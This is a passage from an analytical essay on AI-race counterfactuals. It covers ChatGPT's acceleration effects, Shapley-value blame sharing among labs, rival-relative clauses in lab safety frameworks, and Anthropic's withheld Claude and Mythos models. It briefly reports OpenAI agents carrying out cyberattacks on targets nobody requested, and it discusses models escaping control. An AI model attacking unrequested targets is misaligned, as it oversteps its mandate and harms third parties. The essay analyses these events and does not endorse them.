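The same arithmetic can favour the release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose team wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he wants to replace the race with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. If ChatGPT made governments two percentage points more likely to agree to a ten-year slowdown, the expected gain is also about ten weeks. The formula leaves out this gain if v₁ stands for an ordinary month of public concern. Lasting effects on how companies and governments behave may therefore matter more than whether *d* was four weeks or twelve, and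 they are harder to estimate.

### OpenAI's whole scaling effort

OpenAI's larger bet on scaling language models may have produced shifts of years. The commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* who thought OpenAI had brought ChatGPT-like capabilities forward by 3 to 7 years also thought the world woke up to AI with ChatGPT. On that view, *a* is 3 to 7 years. With v₀ at a fifth of v₁ and *h* at zero, the bet helped if *d* was less than 80 percent of *a*, which is 2.4 years if *a* is 3 and 5.6 years if *a* is 7.

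In one of the commenter's two simplified worlds, only the price of computing power matters, so *d* is zero and the world gains the equivalent of 2.4 to 5.6 post-alarm years. In the other, only technical steps matter, so *d* equals *a* and the world loses 7 to 17 months.

In the intermediate case, where everything except the price of computing power stays three years ahead, the net effect is close to zero. Lead time grows by four months, but the three years lost before the alarm count as 7.2 months, so the net loss is about three months. If v₀ is a tenth of v₁ instead of a fifth, the loss becomes a gain of less than two weeks. Other labs would probably have closed some of the gap without OpenAI, or might have made up for lost time later. Either would make *d* smaller and the result better for OpenAI.

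Christiano made a similar calculation in his reply to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. He found it plausible that making AI look a year better now would bring the end of the process forward by only half a year, because investment, chips and training people all take time. The world would lose a year now but get half a year back later, and would break even if later years were twice as valuable. In the formula, this break-even case sets *a* to one year, *d* to half a year and v₀ to half of v₁. He thought that faster progress had probably been good until around GPT-3, and that the world would probably be better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010. By 2023 he thought faster progress was probably harmful, though he thought he was fairly likely to change his mind later.

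Conjecture, the AI company that published the post, put the turning point at GPT-2. It rejected the assumption that the field was bound to build large general-purpose language models. In its view, researchers might have gone on combining smaller, specialised systems, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 committed the field to one of the worse approaches for safety. If that is true, OpenAI changed what kind of AI people have to make safe, and adding up changes in timing would miss that effect.

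The lost time also may not come back. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technological progress, told Christiano that a very preliminary look at the data showed no sign that a large advance slows later ones.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out which companies lead. Shulman opposed a voluntary pause partly because the companies most worried about extinction would be the ones to stop, leaving the least worried with more influence. Holding back ChatGPT might similarly have given OpenAI's position to a worse company, if OpenAI was better than most of the companies that might have been in its place, as the commenter on its scaling effort thought. But releasing ChatGPT also drew in Google and Microsoft, which Habryka considered much less careful than the people then running the leading labs.

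Countries compete as well. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that if advanced AI takes longer to arrive, society has more time to prepare, but authoritarian countries are likely to control more of the future. A difference of a few weeks would hardly affect that balance, but 3 to 7 years might.

The formula also leaves out any benefits of AI beyond its effect on catastrophic risk. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or nearly 4.8 million over four weeks, many of them from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it if all goes well. Building it then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than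 the 40 they would otherwise have. The model leaves out future generations, who would never be born if humanity went extinct. It also compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom allows for safety research to reduce the risk, he often recommends waiting.

The commenter on OpenAI's scaling instead counted the 3 to 7 years as extra life expectancy "for all of us". People who expect advanced AI to kill everyone count each month of delay as a month of life for the whole world, while those who expect it to cure diseases count it as about five million deaths.

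## When several labs could each have caused the same outcome

The estimates for ChatGPT compare the actual world with one where a single company acts differently and its rivals carry on. That comparison doesn't work when several companies would each have produced the same result. Suppose three labs launch chatbots in the same month, and any one of the chatbots would have been popular enough to start a race by itself. If one lab had not launched, the race would still have started that month, so each lab can truthfully say that it made no difference. But if none of them had launched, there would have been no race.

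AI companies now use this argument about themselves, and some have written versions of it into their safety rules.

### Causes that make no difference

An outcome is overdetermined if it had several causes, each enough to produce it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from the law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company can correctly argue that its own precautions would not have prevented the illness, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable.

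In a case of pre-emption, one cause produces an outcome before another would have. ChatGPT's release is closer to this. If Google would have released its own chatbot some months later, as Sundar Pichai believes, OpenAI pre-empted it.

The philosopher David Lewis had to deal with such cases because he defined causation in terms of counterfactuals. In "Causation" (1973), one event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other, and one event causes another if a chain of such dependences links them. If the neighbour in the house fire example hangs up on hearing the passer-by get through, the rescue doesn't depend on the passer-by's call, because the neighbour would otherwise have finished dialling. But once the neighbour has hung up, the rescue does depend on the dispatcher noting down the passer-by's report, and that note depends on the call. This chain makes the passer-by's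 call, and not the neighbour's unfinished one, a cause of the rescue.

This doesn't help if both callers get through at the same instant. Lewis set such symmetrical cases aside in 1973, saying he had no firm opinions about them that could test a theory. In "Causation as Influence" (2000), he proposed that one event causes another if changing the first in various ways would change whether, when or how the second happens. A product launch easily passes this test, since launching at another time would usually change when its consequences happened.

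OpenAI can therefore have caused the race that began in the winter of 2022 even if Google would have started one by the summer. But Lewis's theory explains what makes one event a cause of another, which is close to what makes the race a downstream effect. It doesn't measure how much better or worse things went because of OpenAI, and that difference could still be a few months or nothing.

### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

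"It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It," a 1975 paper by Jonathan Glover, examines the excuse in its title. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because the research will go ahead anyway. In another, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, and each bandit steals one person's bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits later feel guilty, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers still lose all their food, but each bandit claims to have harmed no one because nobody can notice the loss of one bean.

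Glover replied that when harm comes in degrees, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. If it takes a hundred acts to make a noticeable difference, each act does a hundredth of the harm. This works for the bandits, because each bean they take reduces what is in the bowl, but not for the scientist, whose refusal might not reduce the number of weapons at all. For cases like the scientist's, Glover pointed to side effects, such as the encouragement one person's example gives to others.

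Derek Parfit took the problem further in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One mistake is to judge an act only by its own effects. Parfit imagined two people shooting a third at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to say that neither did anything wrong. According to Parfit, an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

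Parfit excluded bystanders by counting only the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the chatbot example, that group is the three labs. His principle makes them jointly responsible for the race, but it doesn't determine how much of the race to attribute to each lab.

### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide what a group achieves among its members. A member's Shapley value is the average amount that member adds on joining, taken over every possible order in which the members could join one at a time.

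Suppose that labs A, B and C would each, acting alone, bring dangerous AI forward by 24, 18 and 12 months respectively, and that several labs together bring it forward only as much as the fastest of them would alone. With all three at work, dangerous AI arrives 24 months early. Without A it would arrive 18 months early, so A's counterfactual impact is 6 months. Without B or without C it would still arrive 24 months early, so B and C each have an impact of zero. The three impacts add up to 6 months, which leaves 18 of the 24 months unaccounted for.

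| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **13** | **7** | **4** |

The general formula for member *i* of a group of *n* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with *i*) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is what a group S achieves, |S| is its number of members, and the sum covers every group that doesn't include *i*, including the empty one. Lab B adds 18 months on its own, 6 when it joins C alone, and nothing when it joins a group containing A. The first two cases have weights of 1/3 and 1/6, so B's value is 18/3 + 6/6 = 7 months.

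A shortcut also works for this kind of example. Any of the three labs could have delivered the first 12 months, so each gets credit for 4. Only A and B could have delivered the next 6, so each gets 3. Only A could have delivered the last 6, so it gets all of them. Economists use the same rule to divide the cost of a runway among aircraft that need different lengths.

Shapley proved that only his method meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member who never adds anything gets nothing, and a member's share of two separate projects combined is the sum of its shares in each. If each of the three labs could have brought dangerous AI forward by 24 months on its own, each would have a counterfactual impact of zero and a Shapley value of 8 months.

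### Which number to use

If B is deciding whether to stop, and A and C will carry on regardless, the right figure for the delay B would cause is zero. B would give up its revenue and influence, and dangerous AI would arrive on the same day. A manager at B who used the Shapley value would make that sacrifice expecting a seven-month delay that would not happen. For A, the right figure is six months.

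These numbers depend on what the other labs do, however, and that can change.

| What the other labs do | Delay if B stops |
|---|---|
| A and C carry on | 0 months |
| A has already stopped, C carries on | 6 months |
| A and C have both stopped | 18 months |
| A stops only if B does, C carries on | 12 months |

The last row shows the value of a conditional agreement. Even without one, if B thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A would follow its example, stopping has an expected value of 1.2 months rather than zero. That may not be enough to justify stopping.

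A related argument comes from functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as though its choice also determined what everyone who reasons the same way will do. If A and B would each go ahead because the other will, B should compare a world where both go ahead with one where both stop, and the difference is 12 months. One of Anthropic's early investors has conceded that, on this theory, it is fair to criticise people who worry about AI and still invest in it.

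The Shapley value is better suited to assigning credit and blame because it divides all 24 months among the labs. If a government used simple counterfactuals to fine the labs for hastening dangerous AI, it would fine A for 6 months and B and C for none.

Parfit gave a good reason not to base decisions on shares of any kind. A hundred miners are trapped by rising water, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. One of the four could leave and save ten other people single-handed, and a fifth person is ready to take the empty place. Leaving saves 110 people in all, while staying saves 100. Comparing shares leads to the wrong choice, because a quarter of the rescue is 25 lives, which is more than ten. Using the Shapley value leads to the same mistake, because it credits each of the five possible rescuers with 20 lives.

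The shares also depend on who counts as a party. Suppose A could have done nothing without one particular investor. If we count the investor separately, the Shapley values become 5 months for A, 5 for the investor, 9 for B and 5 for C. A and its investor together now account for 10 months, down from 13, and B looks worse than A although nobody has behaved differently. For ChatGPT, the list of parties might include Microsoft, the Google researchers who invented the transformer and the companies that made the chips, and nobody has a neutral way to decide where it ends.

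Calculating Shapley values also requires estimating what every possible group of labs would have achieved. Three labs form seven groups, most of which never existed, and ten labs form 1,023. It is also a strong assumption that a group does only as well as its fastest member, because rivals push each other to hurry. If all three labs together bring dangerous AI forward by 30 months, and the figures for smaller groups stay the same, the Shapley values rise to 15, 9 and 6 months. B's simple counterfactual rises from zero to 6 months. So B's claim that it makes no difference holds only if its presence doesn't make A work faster.

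The orders in the calculation are also imaginary, which causes trouble in cases of pre-emption. Google could have released a chatbot in the autumn of 2022 but did not. If we include Google because it could have, the method assigns it part of the blame for a launch it held back from. The method gives sensible shares only among companies that went ahead, and it does not account for whether they knew the risks or meant well.

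### When the claims add up to too much

Adding up simple counterfactual impacts understates the total effect when labs can replace one another, and overstates it when an outcome needs several contributions. Paul Christiano objected to this overcounting when Oliver Habryka credited ChatGPT with $10 billion of extra AI investment. Suppose the investment required all three of GPT-3, ChatGPT and Microsoft's willingness to invest. Removing any one would lose the whole $10 billion, so their counterfactual impacts add up to $30 billion. Their Shapley values are about $3.3 billion each.

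Christiano was right that such claims can't all be shares of one total. But if OpenAI could have prevented $10 billion by holding back ChatGPT, then $10 billion is the right figure for judging that decision, regardless of what others could also have prevented. Overlap between such figures causes errors only when someone adds them together or uses them to rank the causes.

Conjecture's post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* warned of the opposite danger, that small accelerations add up if everyone excuses their own. People make two excuses. One is that bringing dangerous AI three days closer makes too little difference to matter. This is the bandits' excuse, and the ordinary counterfactual test answers it, as long as nobody rounds three days down to zero.

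A researcher may say that someone else would have published the same idea that week. If that is true of each of a hundred researchers, each one's counterfactual impact is close to zero, and so is the sum. To find the harm, we have to ask what would have happened if all hundred had held back. Christiano estimated that his own work had brought powerful AI a few days closer. That figure measures what he added, so it can be summed with other people's contributions. Labs more often say that their rivals would do the same thing anyway.

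### Safety rules that depend on rivals

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) measured risk partly against competitors' models. The reasoning is that if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company adds little to the world's risk by relaxing its own safeguards.

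OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025. It allows the company to adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a system with high or critical capability and no comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that some experts welcomed the new framework for its clearer risk categories. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom and showed that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions.

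Meta's framework came closest to the simple counterfactual test. Under it, a model was "critical" only if a particular catastrophe would not occur without that model. If two companies release models that could each help a terrorist build the same weapon, removing just one model would not prevent the attack, so on a literal reading neither is critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

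Even as an argument about a single company's effect, the reasoning often fails. A terrorist may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, may find it hard to switch, or may get more help from two models than from one. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people using models that give it. The argument is weakest for loss of control, the danger Pachocki and Critch worry about, because each dangerous model adds to the risk even when others already exist. If each model independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent with two models and 9.6 percent with ten.

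A company also has to know how capable its rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. It is unlikely to be surer about a rival's model than about its own, and even its own can be hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stricter protection, so it applied the protection as a precaution.

If many companies adopt such clauses, the least careful one can set the standard for the rest. Once one lab lapses, the clauses allow the others to relax their own standards, and each can correctly report that it added only a little risk. OpenAI promises to remain more careful than the offending lab, which limits how far its standards can fall, but that limit still depends on the offender. Williams and colleagues point out that this would look odd in aviation, where an airline could hardly ask a regulator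 for looser rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's rules have moved in the same direction. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only after consulting the government and only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the company could loosen them if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause even if rivals did not, so it would no longer hold back a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable or better one.

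Requiring Anthropic to pause only when it is ahead and pausing could delay something is easy to defend as one lab's decision, but it causes a problem when two leading labs follow the same rule. Suppose B catches up with A, so that either could bring dangerous AI forward by 24 months, while C could still bring it forward by only 12. A pause by A or B alone would change nothing, but if both paused, dangerous AI would arrive a year later. The rule requires neither to pause, because each can cite the other's model as the reason its own pause would achieve nothing.

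Anthropic's old promise to pause had some value even when pausing alone would have delayed nothing. A rival that knows where Anthropic will stop can offer to stop there too, or a government can require the rival to. But the promise would also have been expensive to keep. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends dropping the promise as necessary flexibility. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says in its *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She also thinks Anthropic's policies had always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on the harm current chatbots do.

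### The 2026 dispute

The argument became much more public that autumn. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The offering raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The statement's signatories include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

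*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises three charges made by the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement. The charges are that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. None of these charges depends on how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, so "others would build it anyway" does not answer them. A company can break its word or mislead investors even if its rivals would have built the same models on the same day.

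In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) addressed that defence, describing it as the AI companies' excuse that they can't stop the train but can race more safely than the competition. He wasn't confident about whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology on those terms, but he was sure that anyone who does so takes on an even greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". This fits the example of the three labs. If stopping alone would achieve nothing because B's rivals will carry on, the most useful thing B can do is make them less likely to carry on.

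In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

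His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to taking the first step on its own and left the other two to be done jointly, since some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. The simple counterfactual test would divide the steps in roughly the same way, because letting evaluators in does some good whatever rivals do, while slowing down may do almost none unless they slow down too.

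Amodei also defended Anthropic's decision to build advanced AI, arguing that not building it would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) adds the counterfactual claim that a company operating as Anthropic intended could make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist. This claim needs more support than the observation that others would build AI anyway. If rivals are close behind, they will soon have dangerous models of their own, and Anthropic's care with its own models won't make those safer. Anthropic has to change what rivals do or protect people from what they build. Amodei claims that Anthropic's example leads others to adopt better practices and that carefully built AI can help defend against carelessly built AI.

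Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic can't easily claim that it makes no difference to the pace, because that excuse suits labs B and C much better than lab A, and Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race". Amodei thinks a leader also has more influence over safety. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices, and that it could encourage better practices from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, though less powerfully. After the White House accord on AI, Anthropic had said that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei later conceded that this was one of several episodes the company could have handled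 better.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expected Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to spend on safety research when it mattered most. If so, pausing alone would delay the frontier by less than a month, which supports Anthropic's view that a lone pause achieves little. Being in front would also bring dangerous AI less than a month closer, unless Anthropic's presence makes other labs move faster. CA23 considered the strategy deeply flawed but thought Anthropic had probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

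In arguing for a slowdown now, Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. By that reasoning, a month of acceleration by Anthropic did very little harm in 2023 but would do a great deal in 2026.

Karpf objected to the premise that AI's future is inevitable. He argued that regulation changes what companies can profit from, and so changes what they build. An argument that treats rivals' behaviour as fixed leaves this out. Who is predicting the rivals' behaviour also matters. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) described leaving Anthropic after almost two years, partly because of doubts that the world was better off for the company's existence. The letter credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including a delay to its next large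 training run. But it argues that Anthropic justifies its own speed by distrusting its competitors, and so has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them, because a more charitable view of OpenAI would make its own acceleration harder to defend.

Zarkesh thought Anthropic had sped up the race partly by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and that its hostility towards competitors and China had made cooperation harder. If so, Anthropic helped cause the behaviour it uses as an excuse. Zarkesh saw an opening for cooperation in OpenAI's decision to publish its pretraining losses, closely guarded figures that could help labs agree on a common pace. OpenAI published them with no assurance that other labs would do the same, though it may also expect a limit based on those figures to suit it better than its rivals.

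## What happened when a lab held a model back

No one can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, but labs do sometimes finish a model and not release it. Anthropic withheld the first version of its chatbot Claude in 2022. In 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. These decisions are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a lab holds back a model it could release.

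### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Anthropic said it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and tried to be careful even about showing people what its best models could do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said on a podcast, "We were worried that it would kick off an arms race", and added that a race might not leave enough time to build such systems safely. NDTV reported his remarks in February 2026.

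Accounts differ slightly on when Claude could have been released. *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* (Perrigo, 2024) places the decision to hold it back in the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT came out. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei put the delay at roughly six months. Anthropic offered Claude to customers more widely on 14 March 2023, which puts the earlier date in mid-September 2022. A launch around the start of September 2022 fits both accounts.

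OpenAI was also working on chatbots, and at one point considered launching one with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached Sam Altman. He told his staff to get a chatbot ready as fast as they could, and they released ChatGPT two weeks later. This account comes from a June 2026 Reuters story, carried by Daily Sabah, which cited four people familiar with the events.

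If those people are right, Anthropic's unreleased model helped to set off the very race that Anthropic was trying not to start. The possible dates look like this:

| What happens to Claude | First chatbot likely to start a race |
|---|---|
| Anthropic releases it | About September 2022, if people like it |
| Anthropic holds it back, but OpenAI hears about it | 30 November 2022 |
| OpenAI hears nothing, or Anthropic never builds it | Perhaps March 2023 |

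Holding Claude back delayed the race by at most three months, and rumours about Claude may have brought it forward by three and a half. In March 2023, a participant in an online discussion of Anthropic's strategy guessed, with about 30 percent confidence, that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because somebody there had seen or heard about Claude. Someone replied by ranking a lab's options from least to most likely to speed up AI: build nothing, build a model in complete secrecy, build one that competitors find out about, show it off in public, and sell it. Anthropic was trying to be near the top of that list but was in the middle.

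It is not clear how the rumours started. According to *Introducing Claude* (2023), Anthropic had been testing Claude with companies including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo for "the past few months" before the March launch. Some outsiders may therefore have been using Claude by the time OpenAI heard the rumours, and it is hard to keep a model secret while customers are testing it.

The Reuters account also supports the comparison used earlier for ChatGPT, in which GPT-4 arrives fifteen weeks later and has the same effect on the public. According to the account, OpenAI was considering a March launch. But it had not committed to one, and the sources were recalling events from more than three years earlier.

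### What the delay bought

Amodei said that once somebody else had started the race, Anthropic could release its model, "but probably the world gained a few months". People trying to prevent a catastrophe did not get the full benefit of those months, because holding Claude back also kept the public from being alarmed.

Suppose that Claude would have caught on as ChatGPT did, but three months sooner, and that the excitement would have made AI progress 50 percent faster. On these assumptions, the formula used for ChatGPT gives a one-month delay to dangerous AI from holding Claude back. Holding it back also delayed the alarm by three months, so the public had two months' less warning. If a week before the alarm is worth a fifth as much as a week after it, the three extra months before the alarm were worth 0.6 of a month after it. Holding Claude back therefore caused a net loss equivalent to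 1.4 months of post-alarm time, or about six weeks.

It is hard to defend both companies' decisions. If ChatGPT did good by alerting the public to AI, Claude would have done the same good sooner, and Anthropic was wrong to wait. If Anthropic was right not to start a race, OpenAI was presumably wrong to start one about three months later. Defending both decisions requires pointing to a difference between the companies or their products. For example, Claude might have flopped, as Meta's BlenderBot had that August, or a launch by a start-up of about 50 people might have frightened Google less. When Perrigo asked about Anthropic's decision in 2024, Amodei said he suspected it was right but that "it's not totally clear-cut".

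Anthropic was able to study Claude while holding it back. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had been unsure about the safety of such a new technology, which is a good reason to test it first. But at the same event he said that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it. If he is right, six months of work inside the company could not have found everything that public use would have revealed.

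### Whether anything outlasted those months

When a rival releases its own model after three months, holding one back does little more to slow AI development. The race starts a few months later than it would have, and dangerous AI may arrive a few weeks later. But a short delay can still change who leads the field, and this one probably did. Perrigo thought it had likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei says the company "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". According to Reuters, Anthropic then spent about three years catching up with OpenAI before an update to its programming tool reversed its fortunes in late 2025.

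Whether that was good for safety depends on which company one would rather have in the lead. Amodei now argues that a careful lab has much more influence when it leads, which counts against his decision to hold the model back in 2022. If he is right, Anthropic gave up three years of influence to delay a race between labs by a few months.

Anthropic gained some credibility by delaying Claude. *Decoding Intentions*, a CSET report on costly signals that Helen Toner co-wrote, contrasts the delay with OpenAI's conduct and treats it as evidence that Anthropic was willing to avoid a frantic rush. The report uses the term "installment costs" for commitments whose costs come later, in this case the revenue Anthropic gave up. According to Perrigo, the delay led many people in AI safety to find Amodei's warnings more believable than Altman's. Amodei took those warnings to the Senate in July 2023, when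 senators were paying attention largely because of ChatGPT.

The signal has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic's managers knew that releasing Claude could make them rich, but hardly anyone in the industry foresaw how popular a chatbot would be, so they didn't knowingly give up revenue on the scale that ChatGPT later earned. Second, restraint can only reassure a rival that knows about it. OpenAI heard the alarming news that Anthropic had a chatbot, but apparently didn't hear or didn't believe that Anthropic planned to hold it back. Anthropic explained its decision publicly in March 2023, after the race had started.

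Amodei compared his position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners do best together if both stay silent, but each does better for himself by betraying the other. Anthropic held its model back, the equivalent of staying silent, and lost the market. It seems very unlikely that this persuaded other labs to do the same.

### Mythos in 2026

Anthropic was far larger the next time it held back a model, and it did so publicly. On 7 April 2026 it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally. A system card describes a model's abilities and risks. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes the aim as giving defenders a head start before less responsible people had equivalent models. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model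 it did not put on sale.

Willison (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Whoever finds such a flaw can repair it or use it to break in. Anthropic therefore gave the model to companies whose software much of the world depends on, under a programme called Project Glasswing. WaveSpeed lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase among the first partners. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model (Quartz, 2026) and later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

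The general public had to wait about two months for a model of this class. Anthropic's long-term goal was to let customers use such models safely, so it developed the Fable models, which have safeguards that block or limit their performance in risky areas. Fable 5 was out by 11 June. Its successor, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with more of those safeguards turned on. The launch of Fable 5 went badly because Anthropic at first hid from users when a safeguard was affecting their results, a decision that a spokesperson called "the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026).

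*Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had shut down Anthropic's flagship models by 16 June. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations after the government approved this and lifted its export controls on the model. Two further versions followed. Security teams and biologists can now apply for access, but Mythos is still not on general sale.

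It's difficult to say exactly when a rival caught up. The government wanted to assess GPT-5.6 before its full release, which suggests that officials thought it might be in the same class. On a test of hacking skill reported on Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 percent, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent. The two labs' models were given different tasks, so their scores are only roughly comparable. But Mythos 5.1 was an improvement on April's Mythos Preview, so OpenAI had probably reached Mythos Preview's level within eight months of the announcement, and perhaps much sooner. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which is not a Mythos model, scored 67.6 percent with its safeguards off.

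A rival's arrival matters less here than it did in 2022 because the partners used the time to repair flaws. A flaw repaired in May is still repaired when OpenAI has a similar model in the autumn, at least for people who install their updates. Claude's delay postponed a race but had no effect on it after that, whereas two months of repairs can leave everyone better protected for years. That benefit depended on Anthropic giving Mythos to some people while withholding it from others, because the flaws would have stayed open if no one had been given the model.

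Holding Mythos back probably did less to slow the competition. Anthropic published its results in detail, including a score of 93.9 percent on a standard programming test where its previous best model scored 80.8 percent. In 2022 a rumour was enough to make OpenAI finish a product in two weeks, and rivals can learn much more from a long document full of scores. The document also advertises the company. TPI Media Group reported that people met the announcement with both alarm and scepticism, the latter because awe at Anthropic's technology was good for business and for a possible stock market listing.

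This makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice than Amodei suggests when he lists it among the costly things Anthropic has done for safety. Mowshowitz agrees that they were costly, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did. He doesn't say whether Mythos is one of those cases.

### Whether governments needed a public product

Critch defends OpenAI by arguing that people had to use a fallible AI product before society could discuss the danger in concrete terms. If a model that almost nobody could use alarmed governments just as much, OpenAI might have got the same result in 2022 without a public launch.

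Amodei thinks Mythos did have this effect. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he describes years of trying to persuade policymakers who saw AI as something like "the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency". He writes that Mythos Preview then put the risks beyond doubt and that many policymakers became more open to acting. He also welcomes an executive order from the Trump administration as a step towards a larger role for government. If he is right, officials had come to see AI as ordinary because of three years of chatbots, then changed their minds within months because of a restricted model.

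He has reasons to tell the story this way, since his company built Mythos and was proposing legislation in the same essay. His account also leaves out the hearings, the executive order and the Bletchley declaration of 2023, which all came when the most impressive AI product was a chatbot. Perrigo, who interviewed Amodei in 2024, wrote that ChatGPT had woken regulators up.

The US government's actions are better evidence than Amodei's essay. Officials put export controls on Mythos 5, which only a small group of vetted partners could use, so they didn't need ordinary people to try a model before acting on it. A surge in public fear doesn't seem to have pushed them either, since the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI had risen by only two points in the year to June 2026.

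However, the shutdown came just after Fable 5 went on general sale, not in April when Anthropic announced the Preview, so the public release may have prompted it. The government was also already fighting with Anthropic. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and earlier in June its secretary had refused to withdraw the label. Some of the apparent alarm about the model could have been hostility to Anthropic. The later caution over GPT-5.6, a competitor's model, makes hostility less likely to be the full explanation.

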